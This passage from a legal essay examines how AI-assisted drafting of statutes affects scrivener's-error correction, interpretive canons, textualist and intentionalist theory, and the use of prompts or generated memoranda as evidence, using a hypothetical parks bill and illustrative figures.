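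The proposal extends easily to AI-assisted drafting. If a member approves a purpose, a staffer types it into a chatbot and nobody reviews the details, the member is at least as removed from the wording as the members Cross describes. But one of his replies to textualists becomes weaker. The legal scholar Caleb Nelson suggests that judges' reluctance to fix mistakes may encourage members or their staff to proofread. Cross answers that members can't review complex text, whatever the incentive. A staffer who pastes in a chatbot's answer can usually review it, at least well enough to look up a section number, and a court that corrects the mistakes removes a reason to check.

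A more basic objection is that members should catch mistakes themselves when they vote on the text staff have written. Cross expects some commentators to prefer that check to correction by the courts, but responds that the vote is a weak check on words that members are not equipped to review.

### A false cross-reference

The Next Web reports that Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the House drafting office, told Politico that wrong statutory references are "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system". Courts can correct some of these errors.

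Suppose section 4 of the parks bill lets an owner reclaim a vehicle that the department "removed under section 2". Section 2 covers the fine, and the power to remove vehicles is in section 3. The removal rule was section 2 when a chatbot wrote the reference, but somebody later inserted the fine above it.

The nearest precedent is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *U.S. v. Parino-Ramcharan* (2024). An Air Force officer convicted of using LSD wanted the service's chief lawyer to review his case. The statute allowed this for a case "reviewed under section 864 or 865(b)". But section 865(b) covers forwarding records, not reviewing cases, and his case had been reviewed under section 865(d). Three judges read "(b)" as "(d)", and called the slip "a mistake made by someone unfamiliar with the law's object and design", Souter's phrase in the Oregon case. The phrase also fits a chatbot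 that has seen only part of a bill. Two judges dissented, reasoning that Congress could sensibly have decided that officers with light sentences needed only one review.

The parks example is easier because, as printed, the law would let nobody reclaim anything. An American court would almost certainly read "section 2" as "section 3" and let the cyclist reclaim her bicycle. Cross notes that even Judge Bybee, who would confine the doctrine to a few kinds of error, includes wrong cross-references. The British conditions are also met because the purpose is to let owners recover their vehicles, the wrong number is inadvertent, and only one section fits.

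Suppose that the fourth section also makes her pay "the fee in section 210 of the city code". The sponsor wanted the usual $40 fee for an impounded vehicle, which is in section 201. The model had not been given the code and supplied a plausible section number. Section 210 sets a $400 fee for storing property on city land.

Nothing on the page looks wrong. Four hundred dollars is a lot for a bicycle, but a council that wanted its parks empty at night could have chosen it, and *Locke* suggests that judges will not look for the figure legislators had in mind. The second British condition fails as well, because no court could be abundantly sure that the reference was inadvertent. If the sponsor had explained the $40 fee in a public debate before the vote, a British court might be satisfied. But if the code also had a $90 fee for towed vehicles, and the sponsor had promised only "the normal charge",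 the third condition would fail because the court would know that section 210 was wrong but not what to put in its place. The court also could not disregard the reference, as the Supreme Court did in *Chickasaw Nation*, because then there would be no fee at all.

Courts can more easily correct a reference to a provision that does not exist than a mistaken reference to a real provision that plausibly fits. If legislatures use software to remove references of the first kind before a vote, most of the false references that reach judges will be ones they cannot correct.

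### A definition that leaves out Washington, DC

The Next Web reports another example, from a person who works with the House office. A bill that defines "State" as only the 50 states can shut Washington, DC, and tribal nations out of a federal programme. A model could easily write that definition, since most people would say there are 50 states.

Suppose that Congress votes $500 million to help "each State" replace lead pipes in schools, using this definition, and the agency in charge turns Washington, D.C., away. The city loses under the facial test because the sentence is grammatical, the programme works without Washington, and Congress sometimes treats the city differently from the states. It also loses under Cross's proposal, because leaving out one city does not sabotage a national programme. It might win under a more-likely-than-not standard, which Doerfler's criticism points towards,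 by showing that similar programmes nearly always include it.

The British test presents a different obstacle. A judge might well be sure that nobody meant to exclude Washington, but the third condition would still be in doubt because it is unclear what Congress would have written if somebody had noticed. Congress might have added only Washington, or also Puerto Rico, Guam and the tribal nations, and every addition reduces the other recipients' shares of a fixed sum.

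The result could change if a later section of the bill required the mayor of Washington to report how the city had spent its grant. The definition would then contradict the rest of the statute, as the quotation marks did in the Oregon case, and American and British judges could both include Washington with some confidence.

An omission of this kind occurred in the law that authorized Covid-19 payments to households. Some abusive partners kept money meant for the people they abused, and the law did not address this. Wagoner (2022) concludes that courts could not correct the omission, because the doctrine of scrivener's error is "reserved for typo-esque problems", and that Congress had to amend the law.

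*Agency Legislative Fixes* (Osofsky 2020) finds that agencies sometimes repair drafting mistakes themselves because courts are so resistant to doing so. The pipes agency could issue a rule that counts Washington as a state. But the tax authority's generous reading of the Affordable Care Act led to *King*, so such a rule may only send the question back to court.

### What would prove a mistake

Scalia's threshold requires a meaning that somebody "genuinely intended". Goldsworthy (2021) argues in *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism* that this is awkward for Scalia himself, who denied that legislatures have any intention beyond enacting the text. The requirement is also hard to apply to AI-written text. The staffer who asked for a pipes bill may never have thought about Washington, and then there was no intended definition for the text to express badly.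 The third British condition avoids this difficulty because it depends on what Parliament would have enacted if it had noticed the problem, which a court can decide even when nobody had considered the matter.

AI drafting also blurs the line between a scrivener's error and a drafter's error. The majority in *Parino-Ramcharan* distinguished a typing slip, which courts may correct, from a "substantive oversight", which they normally may not. If the staffer is the drafter and the chatbot is the clerk, the 50-state definition is a clerical error, and so is everything else the model got wrong. If the chatbot is the drafter, almost none of its mistakes are clerical. Classifying mistakes by who made them would therefore make the doctrine either far too broad or nearly useless. Judges would do better to ask how clearly the statute and its public record show the mistake and the remedy. Records of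 the prompts could add to that evidence, if a legislature kept them.

AI-assisted drafting may make mistakes more common, which might seem to justify a lower threshold for courts to correct them. The table uses invented figures to illustrate the effect of lowering it. The evidence column gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the surrounding text is if the disputed provision is a mistake than if it is not.

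| Share of such provisions that are mistakes (all figures invented) | Strength of the evidence | Chance that this one is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 34% |
| 5% | 50 | 72% |
| 5%, in a carelessly drafted Act | 20 | 51% |

A judge who corrects whatever is probably a mistake would leave the text alone in the first row and change it in the second. In the third row the odds are nearly even, because a careless Act contains more mistakes but is worse evidence of what the right words were. A judge who insists on 95% would not correct the text in any row. Under the present threshold, more AI errors would leave more errors in force. Under Doerfler's approach, they would also lead to more judicial corrections, including in bills that people wrote with care, because a judge often can't tell which bills those are.

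That would give litigants a reason to blame a chatbot for any clause they disliked. Manning warns that an odd provision may have been included to win somebody's vote, and a court that corrects it undoes the bargain. Few legislators bargain over a wrong section number, but the legislature may have excluded Washington to save money. The third British condition is a good safeguard because a judge who cannot say what the legislature would have enacted has to leave the choice to the legislature.

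People also rely on the printed words. Suppose section 2 of the parks bill fined drivers only in the parks "listed in schedule B", when the council had plainly meant schedule A. A driver who checked schedule B, saw that his park wasn't listed and left his car there overnight should not have to pay the $100 fine, even if the mistake is obvious to a court a year later.

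## Whether it matters who wrote the words

Many textualists think judges should read a statute the same way whether a senator, a lobbyist or a chatbot wrote it, just as a driver who checks schedule B before leaving a car in the park does not care who typed the list. Intentionalists answer that words mean something only because somebody meant something by them. Judges applying the canons could mostly ignore this dispute as long as a person had usually chosen the words.

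Courts and scholars defend the canons on four grounds, and each depends on different facts.

| Reason to follow the canons | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| They describe how drafters write | Drafters usually keep one word for one meaning and change it for another |
| Readers share them as conventions | People who read statutes draw the same inferences from the wording |
| They push legislatures to write carefully | Drafters learn how courts read bills and can act on it |
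| They restrain judges | The canons favour one side in most cases, and judges follow them |

### Drafters' habits

AI-assisted drafting most directly damages the claim that the canons describe drafting, because only that claim is about authors. Surveys of congressional staff had already shown that the description fits human drafters unevenly. *Inside Congress's Mind* (Manning 2015) sets out the legal argument that Gluck and Bressman drew from this, then answers it. Their argument is that most judges describe themselves as Congress's faithful agents, who carry out its decisions, and an agent who interprets instructions using rules that the principal does not use will often get them wrong.

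Gluck and Bressman give the example of *Casey*, in which the Supreme Court compared a law on attorney's fees with 41 other fee statutes. They found that 37 of the 41 came from different committees than the disputed law. Different committees do not share drafting practices, so Gluck and Bressman thought the Court should have set aside the presumption of consistent usage.

A bill that a staffer assembles from several chatbot answers is even harder for a judge acting as Congress's faithful agent to interpret than one drafted by several committees. A diligent judge might learn each committee's usage, but answers to separate prompts may share only the model's general habits, which nobody in Congress adopted as a way of expressing policy.

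### Why textualists look to the reader

Textualists can give up the claim about drafters and still keep the canons. Justice Scalia said that judges should look for an "objectified" intent, which he defined as what "a reasonable person would gather from the text of the law", read alongside the rest of the law (quoted in Doerfler 2017, *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*).

Manning thinks the survey only strengthens doubts about legislative intent, but explains why drafters' actual habits might not matter. If the staff never consciously distinguished "attorney's fee" from "attorney's fee and expert fee", Congress made no decision that a court acting as its faithful agent could find. The canons then serve as "off-the-rack" rules. As long as courts treat the longer phrase as wider, Congress can include or exclude expert fees by adding or omitting a few words. Without that presumption, Congress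 would have to spell out each difference.

Manning also asks why drafters' private habits should bind anyone. Suppose historians discovered that the committee that prepared the final draft of the US Constitution had its own unusual rules for reading legal texts. Manning doubts that anyone would now interpret the Constitution by those rules without asking whether the people who ratified it shared them. There is even less reason for a chatbot's habits to bind anyone, so on this view "motor" has the same effect in section 2 of the parks bill whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

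In *Congressional Insiders and Outsiders*, written when she was a law professor, Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave a democratic reason for courts to ignore how Congress works. She argued that courts should be faithful agents of the people, who usually have no inside knowledge of Congress. She therefore preferred what Tsoi (2025) describes as an outsider approach, which relies on the ordinary meaning of the text, to an insider approach, which draws on Congress's procedures and practices. *Progressive Textualism* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) quotes her view that textualists read "from the perspective of an ordinary English speaker". A staffer's AI chat history is even less visible to the public than a committee's drafting habits, so it should matter even less to Barrett.

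Justice Barrett repeated the point for the Supreme Court's majority in 2026 in *FS Credit Opportunities v. Saba Capital Master Fund*, which concerned whether the Court should recognise an unwritten right to sue under a federal law on investment companies. She wrote that the judge's task is "to read words, not minds". According to Reason's *Justice Barrett v. Justice Jackson On Textualism*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied in dissent that lawmakers pay more attention to committee reports than to a statute's text, and cited Gluck and Bressman. Jackson's approach would help with an accidental word only if a report discussed it, and a chatbot may have written the report too, as Claude wrote the summary of Representative Luna's amendment.

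Gluck and Bressman anticipated the move from actual to objective intent. Manning quotes their answer that the canons drafters reject do not serve even Congress's general, "objective" expectations. They accept that judges could defend such canons on other grounds, such as making the US Code more coherent. But they think judges seldom do so because such a defence fits badly with the idea of a court as Congress's faithful agent and could make the court look "activist".

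This answer does not defeat a canon that rests on readers' conventions. But a judge who relies on those conventions has no ground for Justice Blackmun's refusal in *Russello* to attribute a difference in wording to a drafting mistake.

Tsoi doubts that loyalty to the people leads to textualism. The people might want a government agency to obey a command that only insiders understand. Fair warning matters in criminal law, but a defendant would not necessarily read a statute as a textualist does. The cyclist, for example, deserves a warning before the city punishes her, and an inference from a parking rule in the next section gives her little warning.

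### A single imaginary author

Doerfler agrees with Manning that Congress's intent is a fiction, but argues that readers need it. A federal law requires the President to end certain military operations within 60 days unless Congress "has declared war". Everyone takes this to mean a declaration about the present conflict, although Congress declared war on Japan in 1941. Readers know this only because they assume Congress was trying to limit the President.

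Doerfler proposes that readers pretend each statute has one author and ask what they would conclude about her from the fact that she wrote it. He compares this to a game of cops and robbers, in which Mary may "have a gun" if she is holding a twig.

Reading a statute as if it had a single author can make a spliced bill seem more deliberate than it was. A single author who wrote "vehicle" and then "motor vehicle" a few lines later probably had a reason, so a court would read "vehicle" to include bicycles and the cyclist would lose, even if the two phrases came from separate chatbot answers. Doerfler also says that a statute's context consists of information known to both lawmakers and the public, which excludes a staffer's private use of a chatbot. But if everyone knew that offices routinely pasted bills together from chatbot answers, a reasonable reader would make less of a stray word, as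 people make less of an odd phrase in a text message than in a contract.

Textualists would then have to consider AI-assisted drafting as a general practice, but not the undisclosed drafting history of a particular bill. An exception is a bill whose text reveals that a chatbot helped draft it, as the title of Finegold's Massachusetts bill did.

### Marks that nobody meant

The best-known argument that texts need authors comes from literary theory. In 1982 the critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined someone who finds a verse of a Wordsworth poem written in the sand and then sees a wave leave the next verse behind. They argued that this person must either suppose that somebody wrote the lines or conclude that the marks only look like words. The literary and legal theorist Stanley Fish, whom Rabanos and Spaić quote, similarly argues that readers who find a meaning in black marks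 shaped like "c, a, t" have already assumed a purpose behind them.

Larry Alexander and Saikrishna Prakash brought this argument into law in 2004. In Rabanos and Spaić's summary, their reasoning begins with the point that a text does not identify its own language. The word "gift" on a label, for example, means a present in English and poison in German, and a reader chooses between them by assuming an author who was writing in one language or the other. Alexander also argues that textualists depend on an assumed author whenever they consult context or avoid an absurd result.

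Applied strictly, this argument would make "motor" in section 2 of a chatbot's bill a mark like the wave's if the model meant nothing by it and the staffer never noticed it. But the argument does not require a court to treat the word as blank, and hardly anyone would accept that a court must. The council that passed the bill writes its laws in English, which is enough for a reader to treat "motor" as an English word. The canon of meaningful variation also requires an author who had a reason to prefer "motor vehicle" to "vehicle".

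Richard Ekins, in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), treats the legislature as a speaker. He applies the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers get their meaning across because listeners recognise what they are trying to convey and both sides assume cooperation. The canons resemble the rules Grice described. Under one of these rules, speakers should not give more information than a conversation needs, so a listener who hears an extra word looks for a reason for it, as a court does under the surplusage canon. If a legislature communicates in this way, AI-assisted drafting matters a great deal, because the extra word may have no reason behind it.

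Rabanos and Spaić report that the legal philosopher Francesca Poggi rejects the comparison with conversation. The legislature's intention cannot be the sum of the intentions of the members who voted yes, because the law attributes a statute to the whole legislature, including those who voted no. Poggi accepts that members share an intention to follow a procedure and to give its result the force of law. But approving a text is different from approving one rule the text expresses. Two members can both vote for "no vehicle" while one thinks it covers bicycles and the other thinks it does not.

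### Law without an author's intention

Rabanos and Spaić start from a conflict between theory and practice. Many legal philosophers hold that nobody can make law without intending to, yet Porto Alegre enacted a text that ChatGPT wrote. Either the intention behind the text comes from the person who used the chatbot, or law can exist without an author's intention.

A model's text can borrow a lawmaker's intention only in part. A lawmaker who uses a model for research and writes the bill personally remains its author. If the lawmaker keeps some of the model's wording, it is less clear that anyone intended that wording, although a human review helps. A lawmaker who types a short prompt and submits the answer unchanged, as Rosário did, intends to make a law and to change how people behave. But Rabanos and Spaić find no determinable intention behind the particular words, so a judge cannot interpret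 them by looking for one. If a system someday wrote laws without a human prompt, there would be no lawmaker's intention for the text to borrow.

They therefore conclude that law does not need an authoring intention, and illustrate this with a story. A tribe without formal rules finds a book of commands and decides at a meeting to live by it. The chieftain uses it to settle disputes, and children learn from it how to behave. Then a member of the tribe discovers a field of a thousand cats jumping on typewriters. Their keeper had copied out whatever sounded sensible and left the bound pages in the woods. The man runs home shouting that the tribe has no law.

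Rabanos and Spaić think he is wrong, because the tribe uses the book as law. They draw support from theories that an object's function can depend on how people use it as well as on what its maker wanted. They also rely on the Swedish philosopher Karl Olivecrona, who argued that statutes work without anyone's will behind them. In his view, people obey a text because it has gone through the required formalities and been labeled "law".

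The story removes the writer's intention but keeps the tribe's, since the tribe chose the book at a meeting. It closely parallels a council knowingly voting for a chatbot's bill, and it persuasively shows that such a bill can be law.

Rabanos and Spaić's view is less helpful with the canons. On their view, readers settle a law's content when they give meaning to its words, which they think judges already do with statutes that people wrote. Suppose one rule in the cats' book forbids a "fire" after dark and another punishes anyone who leaves a "cooking fire" unattended. A man lights a torch to find his way home. The chieftain cannot rely on what the cats intended. If the tribe has a custom of giving different phrases different meanings, he can infer that "fire" is the wider term and includes the torch. Without that custom, the difference in wording is not evidence for that reading, because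 nobody produced it on purpose.

### What a vote adopts

Defenders of AI-assisted drafting can say that legislators make the text their own by voting for it, as they have long done with lobbyists' text. This is a good answer to doubts that the bill is binding. Manning makes the general point that members "do not, and need not, know the precise content" of what they vote for to give it legal significance.

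A legislature's vote makes a bill binding whoever drafted it, but the vote is less convincing as evidence that the legislature chose the wording deliberately. A tenant who signs a standard lease must obey even the terms she did not read. But if one clause uses "tenant" and another uses "occupier", nobody would conclude that she meant to distinguish them. One would ask the landlord's lawyer whether the difference was deliberate. A legislature that passes a lobbyist's bill is in much the same position as the tenant, except that the lobbyist probably had a reason for the distinction. If a chatbot drafted the bill, there may have been no reason, and passing the bill does not create one.

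One could reply that legislatures delegate the choice of words, so the delegate's reasons count as theirs. Doerfler considers a comparison with a company, which can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its staff have never heard of, because its members have agreed to leave legal strategy to its general counsel. He argues that members of Congress have not agreed to treat the views of a bill's sponsors as authoritative, and that they share only the intention to enact the text.

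The contrast between a professional drafting office and a chatbot is stronger where the legislature requires the office to prepare every bill, as Wisconsin does. Members there have given one group of lawyers a recognised role in choosing words, which a chatbot on a staffer's computer does not have.

Members can still adopt a particular choice if they have an alternative to consider. If a councillor moves to delete "motor" from section 2 and loses, the council has chosen the word, even if a chatbot first wrote it. If the parks committee debates whether the fine should apply to bicycles and then approves the section, the record is nearly as good evidence of a choice. Rosário adopted the 30-day deadline more fully than his colleagues, who saw it only as part of a complete proposal. A final vote without any discussion of a word is the weakest evidence that the council chose it.

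Section 3 of Finegold's Massachusetts bill, as Rabanos and Spaić quote it, attributed any errors to the bill's "human authors" rather than to ChatGPT. That is a sensible rule about blame, but a legislature can take responsibility for a mistake it did not intend.

Defenders of the vote can also apply Ard's argument about drafting manuals to the canons, and say that members vote for a text as courts will conventionally read it. On this view, the council adopted the inference that "vehicle" is wider than "motor vehicle" because lawyers read such a contrast that way, even if no one chose the word. The argument holds to the extent that the people who read statutes share the canons.

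### Whether readers share the canons

Textualists disagree about who this reader is. Barrett's ordinary English speaker may never have heard of a canon, while Manning's standard, quoted by Selby in *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains*, is "a skilled, objectively reasonable user of words". The legal scholar Ross argues that controversial federal statutes outside criminal law usually address a small community of lawyers, regulators and regulated people.

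If Ross is right, the canons can be genuine conventions even if the public does not know them. But Ross says the community that does know them also consults legislative history, which most textualists reject. Its members would be the first to learn that bills in their field came from chatbots.

Experiments have begun to test whether ordinary readers apply the canons. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez 2025) reports that participants in a 2022 study by Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, implicitly applied the canons on gender and number when they read a rule. Under the number canon, for example, a rule about a person who leaves "a motor vehicle" in the park also covers someone who leaves two. This is good evidence that some canons describe ordinary reading. But the canon of meaningful variation, unlike these two, requires comparing two provisions,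 which few ordinary readers will do.

Martínez ran a much larger, preregistered test. He collected 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow a text's plain meaning and relied on one canon at the expense of another. He then asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers how they understood the disputed words. About three-quarters of participants tended to agree on the reading that one of the canons supported, and the courts had chosen that reading in four out of five cases, compared with the half expected by chance.

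The result supports the reader-based defence, though a reader can reach the same interpretation as a court without using the canon the court cites. The courts also chose the minority reading in about 36 of the 180 disputes. In a typical case a quarter of the participants disagreed with the rest, so a text that seemed plain to the judge was not plain to everyone.

AI authorship does not alter these findings as long as readers do not suspect it. To test what happens when they do, researchers could give two groups the parks bill and tell only one that a staffer had pasted it together from chatbot answers. If that group were much less likely to think that section 1 covered bicycles, the result would show that the convention depends on what readers believe about the author.

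Martínez also gave the disputes to leading AI models. Their predictions of what most readers would think were as accurate as the judges', even after he controlled for the models' prior exposure to the cases. A model can therefore be a reasonable test reader. Before filing the parks bill, a staffer could ask one whether people would take sections 1 and 2 together to ban bicycles, although the model that wrote "motor" did not consider that question.

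### Canons as a penalty for careless drafting

Even a canon that leads courts to misread the present bill might improve later ones, if legislatures respond by removing accidental changes in wording. Manning's account of off-the-rack rules shows how such a canon benefits a legislature that wants two words to differ in meaning, but a legislature that wants no difference has to look for stray synonyms or risk a wrong reading.

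The invented figures from the parks example illustrate how the benefit compares with the risk. Suppose that the legislature intends a difference in meaning in 20 of 100 bills and changes the word in 18 of them. In the other 80, a needless change of word appears in 4 bills if the drafts are carefully edited and in 32 if they are spliced.

| All figures invented | Misread bills if courts treat every change as deliberate | Misread bills if courts ignore the changes |
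|---|---|---|
| Carefully edited drafts | 4 | 18 |
| Spliced drafts | 32 | 18 |

For edited drafts the canon is clearly worth having. For spliced drafts it causes more mistakes than it prevents, unless it leads people to draft differently. It would cause as many mistakes as it prevents if needless changes fell from 40% of drafts to 22.5%, so those who defend the canon as a penalty need to show that it can reduce needless changes at least that much.

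Gluck and Bressman doubt that drafters can learn anything from the canons their respondents rejected, partly because judges apply them so inconsistently. Manning calls the worry about inconsistency fair, but says that in its extreme form it would cast doubt on all statutory interpretation. The drafters were more hopeful, and most told Gluck and Bressman that consistent rulings did or would affect their work.

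Chatbots make the lesson easier to apply, because a staffer can use one to look for stray synonyms. They also make it easier for people who never learned the lesson to write bills. A committee's lawyers may hear that a court has misread their statute and change their practice. But the council member who pasted in section 2 may have left office by the time a court rules, and the cyclist bears the consequences of the mistake.

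### Canons as a restraint on judges

Some judges value the canons because a fixed rule leaves a judge less room to follow personal preferences. That reason applies whether a person or an AI system drafted the statute.

Whether it matters who wrote the words depends on whether the canons give definite answers. In 1950 the law professor Karl Llewellyn argued that in virtually any appeal a judge can find two applicable canons that lead to opposite results. According to *Late-Stage Textualism* (Doerfler 2022), a generation of legal thinkers concluded that the canons were so malleable that they served mostly as pretexts.

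Judges have given this suspicion some support. Gluck and Posner (2018) surveyed 42 judges of the federal appeals courts, and Martínez quotes their remark that the linguistic canons seem to be "window-dressing". Gluck and Posner also found that younger judges, who trained as textualism was rising, were generally more accepting of canons.

Martínez's experiment counts against the harsher charge, that judges use canons only to disguise their preferences. If that were true, their readings should not have matched those of most readers so often. He concludes that judges tend to make a sincere, though imperfect, attempt to follow the text. The two findings are compatible, because a judge may read a provision as most people would and then add a canon to the opinion as support. In that case the ordinary meaning of the words restrains the judge, but the canon does not.

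AI-assisted drafting would then change few results, because an accidental word affects only the cases that a canon decides, such as *Lindh*. In those cases, judges must choose between restraint and accuracy. If they may drop a canon whenever a passage reads like a chatbot's work, it no longer restrains them, because they can say the same of a lawyer's clumsy wording. If they apply the canon to every statute, they remain bound by it but will sometimes enforce a distinction that nobody intended.

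## What courts and legislatures could change

Courts could respond to AI-assisted drafting by keeping the presumptions about wording for every statute, weakening them for all recent statutes, or weakening them only where someone shows that a model wrote the text. Legislatures could instead change how they produce bills so that the presumptions fit the text better.

### Three rules for courts

The invented figures from the parks bill allow a rough comparison. Suppose a legislature passes 1,000 bills, 800 carefully edited and 200 spliced together from separate chatbot answers. It intends a difference in meaning in a fifth of each kind, and marks that difference with a change of word 90% of the time. In the other bills it intends no difference, but a word changes anyway in 5% of the edited bills and 40% of the spliced ones.

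| How courts treat a change of word (all figures invented) | Bills misread |
|---|---|
| As deliberate in every bill | 96 |
| As meaningless in every bill | 180 |
| As meaningless only in spliced bills, if courts identify all of them | 68 |
| As meaningless only in spliced bills, if courts identify a quarter of them | 89 |
| The same, if courts also mistake a tenth of the edited bills for spliced ones | 100 |

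Ignoring every change in wording is the worst rule, because courts lose 180 intended distinctions to avoid 96 accidental ones. It would be better only if spliced drafts made up more than half of all bills. Treating spliced bills differently helps if courts can identify them, but mistaking a modest number of other bills for spliced ones cancels the benefit.

Courts could keep applying the canons to every statute without needing to know how it was drafted. Manning's defence of the canons as off-the-rack rules supports this approach, which also keeps some pressure on drafting offices to check their wording. In the meantime, people such as the cyclist bear the consequences of drafting mistakes.

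A court could also give the canons less weight in recent statutes. In the mixed group of bills, a change of word has a likelihood ratio of 7.5, compared with 18 for edited bills alone. With a ratio of 18, the change of word decides the case if the judge puts the chance of the wider reading at 5% or more based on the other evidence. With a ratio of 7.5, that chance must be at least about 12%. The two weights lead to different results only when the chance is between 5% and 12%, so a moderate weakening would alter few cases.

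Courts could rely less on fine distinctions in wording when they interpret statutes from the period of AI drafting. Shobe's proposal that courts adjust their methods to the period in which Congress drafted a statute comes closest to this approach, but he expected newer statutes to deserve more trust, so using his method to trust them less is an inference. Courts would also need to choose a starting date, which is complicated because legislatures often re-enact old text in new Acts. Drafting offices that still edit carefully would have less reason to do so, because courts would give their distinctions less weight.

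Shobe also suggested applying the whole-act rule only within the part of an omnibus bill that one group of drafters wrote. A judge could extend this to floor amendments, which get the most hurried review and which the public record identifies. The judge would give little weight to differences in wording between an amendment and the rest of the bill, as the Court did in *Gomez-Perez* with provisions enacted at different times. This approach wouldn't require proof that AI was involved, but it would miss bills that an office had combined from separate drafts before introduction.

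### Proving that a model wrote the words

Weakening the canons only for AI-written text requires evidence of how an office produced a bill, and American courts are reluctant to look behind an enacted text. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Field v. Clark* (1892). Marshall Field & Co. and other importers wanted refunds of duties they had paid under a tariff Act of 1890. They alleged that the copy signed by the presiding officers and the President omitted a section on tobacco tax rebates that both houses had passed. They argued that Congress had therefore never passed the signed text and that the whole Act was void.

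Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the Court, agreed that a bill Congress has not passed is not law. But he refused to let the importers use the journals of Congress to contradict the signed copy, called the enrolled bill. Under the enrolled bill rule, the signatures are conclusive evidence that Congress passed the text. Harlan thought courts had to accept them out of respect for an equal branch of government, and that laws should not depend on how subordinate officers kept the journals. He quoted a California court's view that it was better for a provision to occasionally become law "through mistake, or even fraud" than for every Act to be open to attack.

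The U.S. Supreme Court later applied the rule to an Act of a territorial legislature. The states were divided in 1892, and Harlan found in his survey that courts in Virginia, Wisconsin and Wyoming let the journals override the signed copy.

A litigant in federal court therefore cannot use a chatbot's involvement to argue that Congress never passed a section. The rule does not settle what the section means, and judges often consult earlier versions of a bill to decide that, as Justice Souter did in *Lindh*. Still, by inference, Harlan's reasons weigh against relying on private drafting records. He quoted a New Jersey judge who said legislative journals were made from "loose and hasty memoranda" and feared that somebody could destroy a law by adding a few lines to them. A staffer's chat history is less reliable than a journal because the staffer can delete it.

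A statute's text seldom reveals whether AI drafted it. Statutes follow set formulas, and models learned those formulas from statutes, so a stiff or padded style is weak evidence. Authorship is also often mixed, as when a staffer accepts half of a suggested sentence and a lawyer rewrites the verb. According to NPR, FiscalNote sells a platform that tracks legislation, predicts whether bills will pass and assists with drafting. Someone using such a tool might struggle to separate the research from the drafting.

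If AI authorship weakened a canon, any party hurt by that canon would have a reason to look for evidence of AI use. In Congress the search would mostly fail, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from questioning about their legislative acts, and the Supreme Court extended that protection to their aides in *Gravel v. United States* (1972). Courts would learn about AI use mainly from sponsors who volunteer it, such as Kolodin and Finegold. Weakening the canons only for their statutes would penalize disclosure and discourage other offices from it.

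### Prompts as legislative history

A prompt can show what a sponsor wanted better than the resulting bill does. In the first version of the parks example, the council member asked for a bill to keep cars out of parks at night. A judge willing to read that request would rule for the cyclist. A saved conversation also shows which parts of a bill the sponsor requested and which the model added. Rosário's 49-word prompt, for example, could confirm his account that he never asked for the 30-day deadline.

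No scholar seems to have proposed that courts treat prompts as legislative history, but the idea follows naturally from how courts use earlier drafts. In *Chickasaw Nation*, Justice Breyer relied on a published earlier bill to explain a stray reference. But the council member's colleagues never saw the prompt, so it is evidence of one person's aim, not of what the council agreed to.

Prompts are also easy to manufacture. Once lawyers knew that judges read them, a lobbyist's assistant could type "make sure that 'vehicle' includes bicycles" and save the conversation for a future lawsuit. The assistant could also run the request ten times and keep the most useful version. Publishing prompts with the bill before the vote would let members object, but offices would write those prompts for publication and give the real instructions by telephone.

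Using drafting records only to correct mistakes is easier to defend. If the council's clerk had automatically stored the conversation in which a model wrote "the fee in section 210", the record might show that nobody had given the model the city code. This would help to prove an inadvertent mistake, which Lord Nicholls required in *Inco* before a court could change a statute's words. If the prompt included "the usual $40 impound fee", the record would also show what the sponsor wanted. It would be hard to slant because the clerk stored it before anyone knew which reference would cause trouble. A judge would still have to decide whether the council as a whole wanted the $40 fee.

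### Explanatory statements written by models

Some legislatures publish an official statement of reasons with each bill, and judges may rely on it to determine a statute's purpose. A model can write these statements too. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested how closely six models could reproduce the official memoranda for 15 Romanian parliamentary proposals on labour law, criminal law and administrative procedure.

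They gave each model a description of the legal changes and asked for the most likely justification, in Romanian. Each model answered five times per proposal, which produced 450 memoranda. Another model then scored them from 1 to 5 for overall closeness to the official text, coverage of its arguments and factual agreement with it.

Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-chat and GPT-5-mini averaged between 4.63 and 4.64 for closeness, while three of Meta's Llama models scored between 3.75 and 4.00. Average scores were highest (4.53) for proposals that implemented European Union directives or amended procedures, and lowest (3.93) for proposals with particular political motives, such as one that reserved money for a specific religious institution. For the politically motivated proposals, the models wrote plausible general reasons that had no basis in the politics behind the bill. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually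 found the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with invented article numbers or wrong dates.

These scores probably overstate how well the models did, because the judging model never gave less than 3 and tended to favour longer answers. The sample was small, and stronger models now exist. But a better model would not solve the main problem, because the reason for funding one religious institution may not appear in the bill. Parliament did not use any of these memoranda, so the experiment shows only how convincing such a document could be.

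A generated statement can also turn a drafting accident into apparent evidence of a choice. Suppose a staffer pastes the finished parks bill into a chatbot and asks for an explanation. Section 1 uses "vehicle" and section 2 uses "motor vehicle", so the chatbot writes that the ban covers bicycles but the fine does not. A judge who found this statement would take it as confirming the inference from the wording, although the chatbot had only made the same inference from the same words.

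Suppose, using invented figures, that a judge estimates a 36% chance that the legislature chose the distinction in a spliced bill deliberately, and that a statement would mention bicycles 90% of the time if it did. If the distinction was accidental, a statement that a committee member wrote from memory of the debate might mention bicycles 10% of the time, and one that a model wrote from the finished bill might mention them 80% of the time. A mention of bicycles would then raise the judge's estimate to 84% if the committee member wrote the statement, but only to 39% if the model did.

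A generated statement of what a bill would do would count for more if members read it before voting, because they would have had a chance to object. A legislature could get better evidence by requiring sponsors to write the statement before the bill is drafted, and counsel to compare the two. This is an inference from how Ward Hussey worked on tax bills, settling the policy before anyone wrote the text. The requirement would take sponsors some time and would expose those who had no clear policy.

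### States that order courts to give every provision effect

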